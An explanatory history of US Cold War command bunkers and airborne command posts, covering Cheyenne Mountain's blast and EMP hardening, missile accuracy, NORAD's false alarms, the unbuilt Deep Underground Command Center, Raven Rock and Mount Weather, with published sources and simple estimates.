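Popular accounts often rate Cheyenne Mountain at 600 psi, usually without citing an engineering document. Published descriptions of the explosions it was meant to survive provide a partial check on that figure. History of Information reports that planners originally wanted a 70 percent chance that the center would keep working after a five-megaton explosion three nautical miles away. The same page reports in one place that the finished center could withstand a multimegaton explosion at 1.5 nautical miles, and in another, 30 megatons at one nautical mile.

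A standard approximation converts these distances into peak overpressure for an explosion at ground level:

p = 3,300 × (W/R³) + 192 × √(W/R³)

where p is in psi, W is the yield in megatons and R is the distance in thousands of feet. The original aim comes out at only about 8 psi, which would wreck a house but not a reinforced door. Five megatons at 1.5 nautical miles gives about 37 psi, and 30 megatons at one nautical mile gives about 510.

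The published standards therefore differ by a factor of about sixty. The 600 psi figure is close to the most demanding of them, so it is believable, but it remains unconfirmed. At 600 psi, the mountain would have been far harder than the other American command shelters of the time. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) lists the 1961 ratings of those shelters. The highest was 100 psi, at the presidential retreat of Camp David, and the bomb shelter under the White House was rated at 70 psi.

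### Why accuracy defeated hardness

Hardening helps a bunker only if the warhead lands far enough away. The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its warheads are expected to land. US Strategic Command uses essentially the same definition, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

Warheads scatter around the aim point roughly in a bell curve in each direction. From this it follows that the chance of landing within a distance r is 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. The CEP is the distance at which that chance equals one half. Writing the formula in terms of CEP instead of σ gives the probability that one warhead destroys its target:

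P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the warhead still destroys the target. Suppose it is 600 meters, about the distance at which a one-megaton explosion at ground level produces 500 psi. With a CEP of 2,000 meters, a single warhead has about a 6 percent chance of destroying the target, and an attacker would need 37 of them for a 90 percent chance. With a CEP of 500 meters, a single warhead has about a 63 percent chance, and three are enough to pass 90 percent. At 250 meters, the chance for a single warhead is about 98 percent.

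Increasing a warhead's yield is a poor substitute for improving its accuracy, because lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on P as doubling the lethal radius, which takes eight times the yield.

The builder is at a similar disadvantage. At pressures of several hundred psi, overpressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so halving the lethal radius requires a structure about eight times as hard. If CEP shrinks from 2,000 meters to 250, the builder must cut the lethal radius from 600 meters to 75 to keep the attacker's chance of success at 6 percent. That would require about 500 times the original hardness, which no structure could achieve, because a target 75 meters from a one-megaton surface burst would be inside the crater.

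The table shows roughly how much Soviet missiles improved in two decades. The figures are rounded Western estimates of accuracy and yield, and estimates for the same missile can differ by a third or more. The assumed target is the same as before, with a lethal radius of 600 meters for one megaton, adjusted for each warhead's yield.

| Soviet missile (NATO name) | In service from | CEP | Yield of one warhead | Lethal radius | Chance that one warhead succeeds |
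|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-7 | Early 1960s | 2,000 m | 5 megatons | 1,030 m | 17% |
| SS-9 | Late 1960s | 900 m | 20 megatons | 1,630 m | 90% |
| SS-18, early single-warhead version | Mid-1970s | 400 m | 20 megatons | 1,630 m | Over 99% |
| SS-18, later version with ten warheads | About 1980 | 250 m | 0.5 megatons | 480 m | 92% |

The large jump came in the late 1960s, within a few years after the mountain opened, when the Soviet Union combined moderate accuracy with an enormous warhead. Better accuracy later let it get the same result with a fortieth of the yield and put ten of these smaller warheads on one missile.

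These percentages apply only to warheads that arrive and explode. If one in five fails, a 98 percent chance drops to about 78 percent. The formula also treats the target as a point with a single breaking pressure, but a command post under 2,000 feet of granite is more complicated. A one-megaton crater is only about a tenth that deep, so a hit on the summit would not reach the chambers. An attacker would do better to aim at the tunnel entrances, where an explosion could bury the doors and cut off the air intake and the cables. The people inside might well survive, but they could no longer warn anyone of incoming missiles.

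### What official studies expected

Roughton's feature, which the Air Force published for the center's fiftieth anniversary, describes the mountain as built to withstand a direct nuclear attack. Government analysts were much less confident. In February 1961, four months before the digging began, McNamara warned the White House that losing "a dozen or fewer sites" might eliminate all high-level command of the nuclear forces. Wainstein and colleagues report that critics already regarded hardening as a low-confidence measure against the weapons they expected by the mid-to-late 1960s, which fits the SS-9's place in the table. Planners responded by proposing mobile command posts and much deeper bunkers, though the bunkers' antennas would still have been exposed on the surface.

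In *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a 1981 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard concluded that Soviet missiles had become so accurate that virtually any fixed site on the ground had little chance of surviving a direct attack. According to Patton, the Pentagon had assumed since about 1980 that NORAD would last no more than about half an hour if it was targeted in a nuclear exchange.

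Having only half an hour was less of a problem for NORAD than it would have been for a government. NORAD's main wartime job was to judge whether an attack was real, confer with the Pentagon and the bomber command in Omaha, and warn the president, and it had to do nearly all of this before the first missiles landed. Hamre and colleagues point out that under the strategy of the 1960s, the whole command network had to last only long enough to pass on an order to retaliate.

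In 1980 the United States adopted a strategy that allowed for nuclear exchanges lasting weeks or months. The mountain had enough supplies for a month, but its chance of surviving the first day was too low for such a war. NORAD was also the only command in the nuclear network without its own command aircraft, so it had no airborne replacement for the mountain.

### How a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse

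An attacker could also damage the command network with an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), without hitting the mountain. The pulse covers the largest area when a weapon explodes far above the atmosphere.

The explosion gives off gamma rays. Those traveling downward cross nearly empty space until they reach denser air, about 12 to 25 miles above the ground. There they knock electrons out of air molecules and drive them forward at close to the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. Because huge numbers of electrons turn together within a few billionths of a second, they radiate like a transmitting antenna spread across the sky. The electric field at the ground can reach tens of thousands of volts per meter.

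Engineers call this fast pulse E1. It is too quick for many ordinary surge protectors, and it can enter equipment through short wires and circuit boards. A weaker pulse, E2, follows for up to about a second and resembles the pulse from nearby lightning. The slow pulse, E3, can last for minutes. It arises because the expanding fireball and the heated, electrically charged air below it disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through long conductors, especially power lines, and these currents can overheat large transformers.

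The fast pulse travels in straight lines, so it reaches as far as the horizon seen from the explosion. For a burst at height h, that distance along the ground is

d = R × arccos(R/(R + h))

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,370 kilometers, and the angle is in radians. At a height of 400 kilometers, d is about 2,200 kilometers, or nearly 1,400 miles. One such explosion over the central United States would expose almost all of the mainland, and nobody on the ground would feel a blast.

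### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 250 miles above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Honolulu, about 900 miles away, was well within line of sight of the explosion. About 300 streetlights went out there, burglar alarms sounded, and a telephone company's microwave link between islands failed. The electromagnetic pulse was stronger than scientists had predicted and exceeded the range of some of their instruments. Electrons from the explosion also became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and their radiation disabled several satellites over the following months.

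This was minor damage for so large a weapon, but Hawaii in 1962 was a mild test. Much of its equipment used vacuum tubes and mechanical switches, which tolerate far higher voltages than microchips do, and its power lines were too short for the slow pulse to build up large currents. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year better represented conditions on a continent. Russian scientists later reported that one test knocked out a telephone line more than 500 kilometers long and damaged a power system connected to a buried cable.

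Hamre and colleagues found that experts still disagreed in 1981 about how serious the effects of electromagnetic pulse would be. Some expected immediate and widespread disruption, and others were less pessimistic. Hamre and colleagues judged that the risk had grown since the 1960s because the command network had come to rely on digital electronics that run on very low voltages. They also judged that only a small part of the network had any protection.

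### Keeping the pulse out

Cheyenne Mountain's designers planned for EMP from the start. A closed metal shell blocks an electric field because the field drives currents in the metal, and these currents produce an opposing field that cancels it inside. The buildings' walls are steel plates three-eighths of an inch thick. At a frequency of one megahertz, typical of the fast pulse, a field fades within a few hundredths of a millimeter of steel, so the plates are hundreds of times thicker than they need to be. The weak points are gaps, so the builders welded the plates together continuously.

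Steven Rose, a deputy director at the base, described the granite to Roughton as a natural shield and called the mountain the top-rated EMP-protected site. Hundreds of meters of rock greatly weaken the fast pulse, but granite conducts poorly and lower frequencies pass through it much more easily, so the steel adds protection that the rock doesn't provide.

No command post can be a perfectly closed box, because people, air, electricity and messages have to get in. Any wire that crosses the wall can pick up current outside and carry it indoors, however thick the wall is. Engineers deal with the openings in several ways:

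- Surge arresters at the point of entry conduct as soon as the voltage rises too high, and send the excess into the ground.
- Filters on power lines let through the slow alternating current of the electricity supply and block the much faster pulse.
- Narrow metal tubes or honeycombs in the ventilation openings let air through but are too narrow for radio waves of most of the pulse's frequencies.
- Glass fiber carries messages as light and has no metal for the pulse to act on, provided that the cable has no metal reinforcement and that the equipment at both ends is shielded.
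- Generators inside the shield allow the crew to disconnect from the public electricity supply, whose long lines collect the most current from the slow pulse.

Burying a cable helps protect it from blast and reduces the current that the fast pulse induces in it. But the slow pulse reaches underground, as the damage in Kazakhstan showed. Buried cables also have to surface somewhere. According to Wainstein and colleagues, most military landlines in 1961 followed commercial routes through or near likely targets. In 1964, AT&T opened a hardened cable across the United States, with underground stations and a route that avoided major cities.

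The radars, satellite ground stations and antennas that supplied NORAD with information had to remain outside the mountain. In 1981 there were 13 ground radar sites for missile warning. Shielding could protect some of the electronics at these sites, but it could not stop nuclear explosions from ionizing the upper atmosphere. Hamre and colleagues warned that this ionization could black out long-distance high-frequency radio for hours, though higher frequencies would suffer less. The Soviet Union could also jam transmissions, and sabotage of a few sites might make the warning information unclear for long enough to matter.

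*Attack Warning* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Air Force had put off building EMP-protected links between NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain center and its backup sites, chiefly a computer center at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The work would have cost roughly $45 million. The Defense Department replied that the protection was not critical, but GAO found that the department's own planning documents had required it since 1986. Without it, an EMP could have left two working command centers unable to exchange information.

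### False warnings and an expensive repair

The most serious failures at Cheyenne Mountain originated inside the complex. In November 1979, a test scenario of a missile attack reached the live warning system by mistake. For about three minutes, consoles in the command post showed an attack on North America, and the same data went to other command centers. Laslie writes that about eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident no attack was under way. A submarine-launched missile could arrive within 15 minutes, so ruling out an attack took more than half the time a president might have had to decide.

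In June 1980 a failed computer chip sent false missile warnings to the bomber command and to the Pentagon's main and alternate command posts. The doors, springs and shielding were irrelevant to both events, because the false data traveled over lines that were working properly. The rule that two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and ground radars, must detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed did help, because a false message inside the mountain could not change the readings from a radar in Greenland.

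GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) recommended a more stable electricity supply for the computers and support for replacing them. It also asked the Pentagon to let NORAD buy computers suited to its work instead of making it use the standard military machines. Patton traces the problem back to May 1966, when NORAD's generals were already asking for new computers a month after moving in. The replacement they got in 1979 was officially only as capable as the 1966 system.

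The Air Force started five modernization programs in the early 1980s and merged them in 1989. The following year it told Congress that the work would cost $1.58 billion. GAO's *Attack Warning* put the cost at over $1.9 billion, because the Air Force's estimate left out testing, maintenance and some requirements, including the protected links. No single office was responsible for making the parts work together. Patton gives the final cost as $1.8 billion, which is more than twice the cost of building the entire complex, even after adjusting for inflation.

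The new software had errors too. One program multiplied the yield of nuclear explosions by ten until programmers corrected it in 1997. Patton also reports that tracking just 50 targets at a time overwhelmed the system. The computers became obsolete repeatedly in those thirty years, while the granite needed little attention.

### Out of the mountain and partly back

In July 2006 Admiral Timothy Keating, who commanded both NORAD and the newer US Northern Command, announced that NORAD's command center would move to the headquarters at Peterson Air Force Base, across the city. Northern Command's center was already there. Exercises in 2005 had persuaded Keating that running two centers slowed urgent decisions. The combined center was operating by the end of May 2008.

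GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2008) examined the Pentagon's case for the move. The Pentagon had compared three plans over ten years:

| Plan | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep two separate command centers | $20.0 million |
| Combine them at Peterson and keep using computers in the mountain | $71.8 million |
| Combine them at Peterson and duplicate the mountain's computers there | $137.0 million |

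Managers scored the benefits of each plan, and the Pentagon divided each plan's cost by its score. The plan to combine the centers but keep the mountain's computers ranked first. The auditors found the scores subjective and calculated that the plan for separate centers would have ranked first if its score had been just 5 percent higher, a possibility the Pentagon had not tested.

The security findings were more worrying. The Air Force put the functions moving to Peterson in its highest protection category, but the new center needed three waivers from security rules, all approved days before it had to comply. The auditors also found that the security assessment had left out some key threats, which remain classified. Pentagon officials considered those threats unlikely but could not produce documents to support this. After the report, they brought in Sandia National Laboratories to help assess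 the full range of threats.

The Washington Times (2010) obtained government documents that named some of the weaknesses. A truck bomb could explode on the road just outside the base, an attack could come by aircraft from the city's airport next door, and the building had little protection against EMP. NORAD's spokesman said the command had dealt with the known vulnerabilities, but conceded that EMP was still a concern and said a project to meet the mountain's old standard was under way. The article gives an estimate of $18 billion to build another Cheyenne Mountain.

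The case for moving still had some merit. NORAD told the newspaper that the combined center had coordinated at once with the FBI and the Canadian police when someone flew a stolen light aircraft over the border in 2009. Such incidents are far more common than nuclear attacks, and the mountain would probably not have survived a determined nuclear attack. But the move gave up protection against weaker threats the mountain could have withstood, such as a truck bomb or a distant high-altitude explosion.

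NORAD never left the mountain completely. It still collected the warning data in a small room there and sent them to Peterson, the White House and several air bases, so the new center depended on the old one and on the line between them. In 2015 Admiral William Gortney, then NORAD's commander, told reporters that the military was moving communications equipment back into the mountain because the site was already hardened against EMP.

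The mountain is now a training site and the alternate command center for NORAD and Northern Command, according to U.S. Space Force. Behar reports that the staff would return if an attack seemed imminent. They would have to leave before a missile warning came, because the main command center is on the opposite side of Colorado Springs and the drive takes longer than the fifteen minutes or so that a warning might allow. The Greenbrier had the same weakness on a larger scale, which made it useless in a surprise attack.

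The coronavirus was a slower danger and left enough time to move people into the mountain. In March 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy isolated some of the watch crews there, away from their families and colleagues, so that an outbreak at Peterson could not put every crew out of action at once.

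## The Deep Underground Command Center and its mobile rivals

Between 1962 and 1965, Pentagon officials promoted the Deep Underground Command Center, a bunker about 3,500 feet under Washington, much deeper than the chambers at Cheyenne Mountain. Nobody built it, but in debating it officials had to compare deep shelters with moving ones. The history blog Atomic Skies (2012) describes the choice as one between hardness and mobility. The government could shelter the president too deep for any bomb to reach, or keep him moving by plane, train or ship so that the Soviet Union couldn't find him. The purpose was to keep a president alive long enough to make a considered decision, so that the nuclear forces would neither be paralyzed nor have to retaliate automatically.

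### Four centers and an absent president

In February 1962 Defense Secretary McNamara approved a network of four command centers. One was an unhardened room in the Pentagon, and another was underground at Raven Rock, Pennsylvania. The two mobile centers were a Navy command ship and a converted tanker aircraft at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. The Army had also fitted out a train, but it did not become part of the network.

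The president was unlikely to be in any of the four when an attack came. Wainstein and colleagues describe a 1962 interagency study that found it would be almost impossible to move him out of Washington during a crisis. One White House aide said that the closer the country came to an emergency, the more the president needed to be in the capital.

The War Zone's *The Pentagon's Plan To Build A Secret Super Command Bunker* quotes a draft memorandum from McNamara's office to President Kennedy, dated November 7, 1963. The office estimated that six to ten 10-megaton weapons would probably eliminate the fixed centers and their communications. Only the aircraft and ships would survive. But an aircraft at Andrews would need 10 to 15 minutes to take off and another 10 to get clear of a 50-megaton explosion over the base. The ship was 30 to 60 minutes' flying time from Washington. Both times exceeded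 the longest tactical warning the office expected.

Even the takeoff time was optimistic if the president had to get to Andrews first. The Air Force historian Berger (1964) reports in *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963* that Air Force crews testing a similar converted tanker, with no passenger to wait for, averaged about 11 minutes from an unannounced order to takeoff.

### The November 1963 plan

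The proposed bunker would have lain under the Potomac River, between the Pentagon and the White House. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, had put the idea to McNamara in January 1962. By late 1963 there were two versions, each able to support its occupants for at least 30 days:

| | Austere version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 300 |
| Floor space | 10,000 square feet | 100,000 square feet |
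| Estimated cost | $110 million | $310 million |
| Cost per person | $2.2 million | About $1 million |

Per person, even the larger version would have cost about 80 times as much as the Greenbrier bunker. (Wainstein and colleagues give $310 million as the price of the smaller version, but the 1963 plan and a later military memorandum both give that figure for 300 people.)

The designers wanted the bunker to survive several surface explosions of 100 to 200 megatons each, as well as weapons of up to 100 megatons that burrowed 70 to 100 feet into the ground before exploding. No weapon that large existed, since the biggest bomb the Soviet Union ever tested, in 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

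The bunker's depth was at least plausible. A one-megaton surface burst leaves a crater 200 feet deep, and crater depth grows no faster than the cube root of the yield, so a 200-megaton burst would leave a crater less than 1,200 feet deep, about a third of the way to the bunker. The remaining danger was the shock traveling down through the rock. Estimates that the bunker could withstand 5,000 to 10,000 psi came from theoretical calculations, and some officials considered them speculation.

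Elevators with discreet entrances would have taken officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department to an underground rapid transit system. Officials could have reached the deep tunnels within 10 minutes and the bunker within 15. That was faster than escaping by air, but it would have taken all the warning time that the new missile radars could provide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would have arrived sooner. Wainstein and colleagues report that a Pentagon evaluation group judged in 1968 that the Soviet Union could kill the president, the vice president and the 14 other successors within five or six minutes of launching its first missile.

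Hitch's partial answer to this was that the bunker could include an ordinary office where senior officials such as McNamara would work for a day every week or two, so one of them might already be underground when an attack came. This would have protected a successor more reliably than the president. McNamara also argued that the bunker would help prevent a war, because the Soviet Union would see that it could not destroy the American command and that the United States was willing to fight.

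### Alive but unable to communicate

In December 1963 McNamara approved planning for a 50-person bunker that could be enlarged later. On January 10 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) told him that they could not justify it as a military command center. They thought 50 places would be enough only for survival, and that even the larger, 300-person version would be too small for the staff needed to run a nuclear war. The larger version would also cost $310 million, over 36 percent of the roughly $860 million planned for the command network over five years. That price covered little more than construction and did not include communications equipment.

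Their strongest objection was that the president might survive but be unable to give an order. They called the antenna the weakest link in any hardened communications system, because a bunker can be thousands of feet down but its ordinary radio antennas must be at or near the surface. A 100-megaton air burst could produce 5 psi of overpressure about 20 miles away. Engineers could build antennas to withstand more than that, but not a direct hit, and any cable between the bunker and an antenna also had to survive the ground shock.

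The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore thought that the bunker's communications would depend mainly on having many antennas. If each of n antennas has an independent chance q of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each antenna had a 10 percent chance of surviving, 22 of them would give a 90 percent chance that at least one survived. This assumes that their chances are independent, which would be true only if the antennas were far apart, because a single very large explosion could destroy a whole group. Spacing them out would require long tunnels or cables, which the ground shock could break in more places.

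Sending radio signals through the rock would avoid surface antennas, but rock absorbs most radio waves. The distance over which a signal's strength falls to about 37 percent is roughly

δ = 500 × √(ρ/f)

where δ is in meters, ρ is the rock's electrical resistivity in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. For rock of 1,000 ohm-meters, δ is about 16 meters at one megahertz. A signal from 3,500 feet down would weaken by that factor 67 times over, leaving nothing to detect. At 100 hertz, about half its strength would reach the surface. But such low frequencies carry very little information and need enormous antennas. The Navy later built a transmitter near this frequency to contact submarines, and it took about 15 minutes to send a three-letter code. In 1964 the Chiefs reported that research on transmission through the earth had not gone far enough to show whether it would work.

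Escape was just as uncertain, because the explosions the bunker was meant to survive would have buried or flooded the shafts above it. The Chiefs conceded that the bunker could still be useful as an emergency shelter for the president if its designers could assure both escape and communications, but they doubted either was possible after a direct attack with large weapons.

The Chiefs also had an interest in the outcome, because building the bunker would have meant closing the center at Raven Rock and cutting back the others. Their figures changed when Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance asked that August what the bunker needed to do and how many people it needed to hold. In their reply, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) asked for about 50 military staff and identified about 175 others for maintenance, communications, security and housekeeping. That would have left about 75 of the larger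 version's 300 places for the president and the civilian government, which seems tight but workable. The smaller version could not have held even the military's share.

To keep the staff that small, the Chiefs expected surviving command centers elsewhere to supply most of the information. So the bunker would have depended on the centers it was meant to improve on, and on an antenna to reach them.

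By February the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965) were more favorable. They described the bunker as a potentially effective way to assure the survival of the presidency to an extent that the existing network did not. They were responding to a Pentagon study that assumed the president was extremely unlikely to leave Washington in a crisis. As they read the study, he would enter a protected center only if he could manage the crisis there as well as from the Cabinet Room. The study also concluded that if an attack came without warning in a time of calm, the centers would give him or his successors only marginal protection, wherever they were located.

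McNamara's office had the better argument on access, and the Chiefs had the better one on communications. Which mattered more depended on whether the bunker was meant for recovery or command. A president who emerged after a month could still lead a recovery, but one who had to decide on retaliation within minutes needed a working link to the forces. The project's name and most of its justification concerned command, so communications mattered more.

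### The bomber command gives up its own bunker

The Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, had already begun planning a similar bunker in 1961. Its Deep Underground Support Center would also have been 3,500 feet down. About 213 people would have worked there for up to 30 days, processing information for commanders in the air. General Thomas Power, who headed the command, supported it strongly at first and asked for twice the original floor space.

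According to Berger, the Air Force's senior council worried in April 1962 that the center might survive existing weapons but not future ones that penetrated the ground. The council also thought it unwise to make the response to an attack depend on a single place. A study group then considered alternatives, including ships, submarines, blimps and trucks, but still recommended building underground.

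The location was harder to settle. Power's staff wanted a site near Pawnee City, about 75 miles from headquarters. An old mine at Cripple Creek, Colorado, would have saved an estimated $22 million, but the staff considered it too remote. A panel had ruled out Offutt itself because of severe groundwater problems. McNamara approved Cripple Creek in principle in November 1962. By then, the plan was to build the center about 4,100 feet down and have it able to operate sealed for nine weeks. In March 1963 Power told the Joint Chiefs that if the center was necessary at all, it belonged at Offutt. Otherwise he preferred aircraft that could stay up for a long time. The Chiefs withdrew their support in April, and McNamara stopped the work in May.

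Cost also counted against the Deep Underground Command Center. Wainstein and colleagues report that its estimated cost rose from under $100 million to over $200 million and that its opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969.

Power already had a working alternative. Since February 3, 1961, his command had kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times. A replacement took off three times a day and flew for about eight and a half hours, carrying a general and a small staff. From December 1964, if the aircraft lost contact with the command's control network and its crew observed a nuclear explosion over Offutt, the general on board automatically became acting commander. He could put the forces on their highest alert, but still needed a valid order from the Joint Chiefs to launch a nuclear attack.

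### What movement buys and what it costs

Accurate missiles threaten a bunker because it cannot move, but an aircraft or ship has no fixed aim point. Suppose that the attacker knows where it was when the missiles were launched, but not which way it went. To cover every place it could have reached, the attacker needs roughly

N = (v × t / r)²

weapons, where v is the target's speed, t is the missile's flight time and r is the distance at which one explosion disables the target. The real number would be somewhat higher, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap.

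If an aircraft flies at 500 miles per hour and missiles take half an hour to arrive, an attacker needs about 460 one-megaton weapons to cover the area the aircraft could reach. This assumes that 1 psi is enough to bring the aircraft down, which makes the lethal radius r of each weapon 11.6 miles. A ship moving at 30 knots might withstand nearly 5 psi, which reduces r to about 4.4 miles, but the ship could travel so much less far that about 15 weapons would cover the area. About 50 weapons would be enough for an aircraft that left a known runway just ten minutes earlier, so mobility protects an aircraft well only after it has had time to get away.

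The two command ships were the *Northampton*, a cruiser, and the *Wright*, a converted aircraft carrier. One was always at sea, usually in or near the Chesapeake Bay so that the president could reach it. Even within the Navy, most people thought ships so slow and so close to Washington could not escape a watchful opponent. Sending them farther out would have made them harder to find but also harder for the president to reach.

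| Command post | Time for the president to reach safety | Endurance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep bunker, as planned | 15 minutes | 30 days | Surface antennas and exits |
| Aircraft at Andrews | At least 20 to 25 minutes | 15 hours without refueling, later 20 | Little space, and dependence on bases and fuel |
| Command ship | 30 to 60 minutes | 2 weeks, later 2 months | Slow and easy to track |

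The presidential aircraft could operate for about 10 days with a national command group on board, alternating flights with time on the ground, if runways, fuel and maintenance crews survived. It had only about 900 square feet of floor space, less than a tenth of the smaller bunker's. Wainstein and colleagues describe the Strategic Air Command's version as little more than a platform for receiving and retransmitting emergency messages. It had no room for enough staff to work out what an attack had destroyed, and efforts to shrink computers to fit had not succeeded.

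An aircraft, however, carries its antennas with it. Berger reports tests in which an aircraft trailed a long wire and sent low-frequency signals up to 1,100 miles. High-altitude nuclear explosions disturb these signals less than they disturb ordinary long-distance radio, so the aircraft offered a partial solution to the problem the Joint Chiefs had identified with the underground center.

Command aircraft were vulnerable too. In 1972, according to Wainstein and colleagues, the Pentagon's evaluation group found that every base the aircraft used was within 13.8 minutes' missile flight of possible Soviet submarine positions. The crews were on 15-minute alert, so a surprise attack could destroy the aircraft before takeoff. Looking Glass avoided this danger by flying constantly, but the president's aircraft waited on the ground. Enemy planes might also home in on the command aircraft's radio transmissions,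 and Looking Glass's wartime flight path was so small that the Soviet Union might try to saturate it with missiles.

### The bunker's end and the aircraft that remained

The House Armed Services Committee refused to provide all the money McNamara wanted for the Washington bunker, and the Vietnam War was a more urgent expense. President Johnson rejected the project in 1965. In an article quoted by The War Zone, Spurgeon Keeny, a member of Johnson's National Security Council staff, recalled that at the budget meeting the president asked what the item was, swore at length and said he had no intention of hiding in an expensive hole while Washington burned. Keeny's memory of the details may be unreliable, because he remembered the bunker as designed for a 20-megaton explosion, far below the figures in the 1963 plan.

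The Navy retired both command ships in 1970. By then the Pentagon wanted a larger aircraft, with room for more staff and better communications. After considering a military transport, officials chose the Boeing 747 in 1971. The first version, the E-4A, entered service in the 1970s, and the Air Force later upgraded the fleet to the E-4B.

The idea of a deep bunker returned in 1977, when the Army Corps of Engineers set up an office to design an alternate command center deep underground, with separate chambers for people, power, fuel and water and more than three miles of air tunnels. A 1978 Defense Nuclear Agency report called a deeply buried center "an attractive option" and described laboratory tests of boreholes for armored communications cables. The Pentagon canceled the program in 1979.

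Four E-4Bs still serve as the president's airborne command post in 2026. Each can carry more than 100 people and fly for about 12 hours without refueling, or for days with refueling from tanker aircraft. But the airframes are about half a century old. In April 2024 the Air Force gave Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract worth about $13 billion to develop and build their replacement, the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, from secondhand Boeing 747-8 airliners. Test flights began in 2025, and the contract runs until 2036.

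## Raven Rock, Mount Weather and what continuity of government cost

The government began tunneling into two mountains outside Washington before the Pentagon considered a deep bunker or a presidential command aircraft. Raven Rock, in southern Pennsylvania, became the military's alternate command center in 1953. Mount Weather, in Virginia, opened in 1958 for the civilian side of the executive branch.

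### The alternate Pentagon

In September 1946 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, forwarded a Senate committee chairman's request for a study of how to make the country harder to attack. Wainstein and colleagues trace Raven Rock to that study. By 1948 the Joint Chiefs wanted a protected command post for running a war. President Truman approved an alternate site in January 1950, and in May officials chose Fort Ritchie, an Army post in Maryland. Raven Rock's tunnels are a few miles from the fort, in Pennsylvania.

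At first the Pentagon planned to leave the command post unstaffed until danger was imminent. Once an attack was confirmed, battle staffs would travel from Washington to the mountain and take control of the forces from there, but nobody had settled how they would make the trip. In 1952 the Air Force asked for a small permanent crew at the site but did not get one. The Chiefs accepted the idea only in October 1960, when missiles had made a last-minute move hopeless. From July 1961 the site had a standby staff of 228, made up of a command and administrative section and five battle teams that were based around Washington and took turns at the mountain.

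In wartime many more people would have gone there. The Chiefs set a limit of 3,000 people in January 1961, then cut it to 2,200 until workers had finished more space. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* (1992) gives the floor area as 265,000 square feet, or about 120 square feet for each of the 2,200.

By 1963 Raven Rock could withstand about 140 psi of blast pressure and operate sealed for about 30 days. Later in the 1960s the Pentagon strengthened it to 400 psi. By the standard approximation for blast, a one-megaton surface burst then had to be within about 2,100 feet to destroy the site, rather than 3,100. The chance that one warhead from an SS-7, an inaccurate Soviet missile of the early 1960s, would destroy it fell from about 37 percent to 19. But the SS-9 arrived in the same decade, and for one of its warheads the chance fell only from over 99 percent to about 93.

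In February 1965, the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded to the Pentagon's study of presidential command and defended keeping Raven Rock continuously staffed. The study had not explicitly recommended this, and its summary called the site unsuited to a president in an intense crisis or at the start of a nuclear war. The Chiefs answered that a president at Raven Rock would have his military staff with him, which would be harder to arrange at Camp David or at another site whose name censors removed from the published memorandum. They added that there would be no clear boundary between the first exchange of a nuclear war and the long aftermath, so it would be better to direct both from one place.

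Their best argument was that the staff at Raven Rock could serve a president who was somewhere else. If the mountain and its antennas survived an attack, a team already inside could assess the damage and radio the results to the cramped command aircraft.

### The civilian capital

Mount Weather was a weather station and then a mine. Time's *Civil Defense Doomsday Hideaway* (1991), which draws on government records and more than 100 interviews, reports that the Bureau of Mines took over the site in 1936. The bureau dug an experimental tunnel a quarter of a mile long, 250 to 300 feet below the surface, and set off dynamite inside to study how shock traveled through the rock. In 1953 it reported that the rock was exceptionally hard, and the next year it began enlarging the mine into a complex of about 200,000 square feet. Crews sank 21,000 iron bolts into the rock above the tunnels and rooms.

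Julius Becton, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), believed the entrance would withstand any nuclear weapon, but some weapons experts told Time that a direct hit would destroy the site. They were probably right about the largest Soviet warheads. A 20-megaton surface burst could leave a crater more than 400 feet deep in ordinary ground, deeper than the original tunnel, though the crater would be shallower in hard rock.

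The complex had a hospital, a television studio, a power plant and underground ponds for drinking water and cooling. Two tanks together held another 250,000 gallons, enough to give 2,000 people about four gallons each a day for a month. The staff tracked the whereabouts of everyone in line to succeed the president. Sensors around the country would have lit some of the hundreds of small bulbs on a wall map to show where nuclear weapons had exploded.

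Mount Weather went on full alert only once, according to Time, when a power failure darkened much of the Northeast on November 9, 1965. Its director, J. Leo Bourassa, feared a nuclear strike and ordered the staff to report. Officials had worried that employees would stay home because the site had no room for their families, but more than 80 percent came in. The turnout is encouraging evidence about the shelter's staff, but weaker evidence about the officials who were supposed to join them, who lived farther away and would have had to leave their families in Washington, the most likely target. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official during the Cuban missile crisis, said he had never taken the plan very seriously for that reason. The helicopter flight from the White House also took about 20 minutes, longer than a missile from a nearby submarine would take to arrive.

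The division between Raven Rock as the military site and Mount Weather as the civilian one was also weaker than it looked. Defense Department civilians wanted more space at Raven Rock, but the Joint Chiefs resisted, arguing that the site existed to direct combat forces. In 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates requested room for the White House and the State Department as well. The Chiefs replied that military needs made this impossible, but Gates ordered it anyway. Wainstein and colleagues explain that a president who moved to Raven Rock would want his civilian advisers with him, and that if he stayed in Washington or at Camp David, they would stay too. It therefore began to seem that at most one emergency center would have much influence on national decisions, and that it would be the military one.

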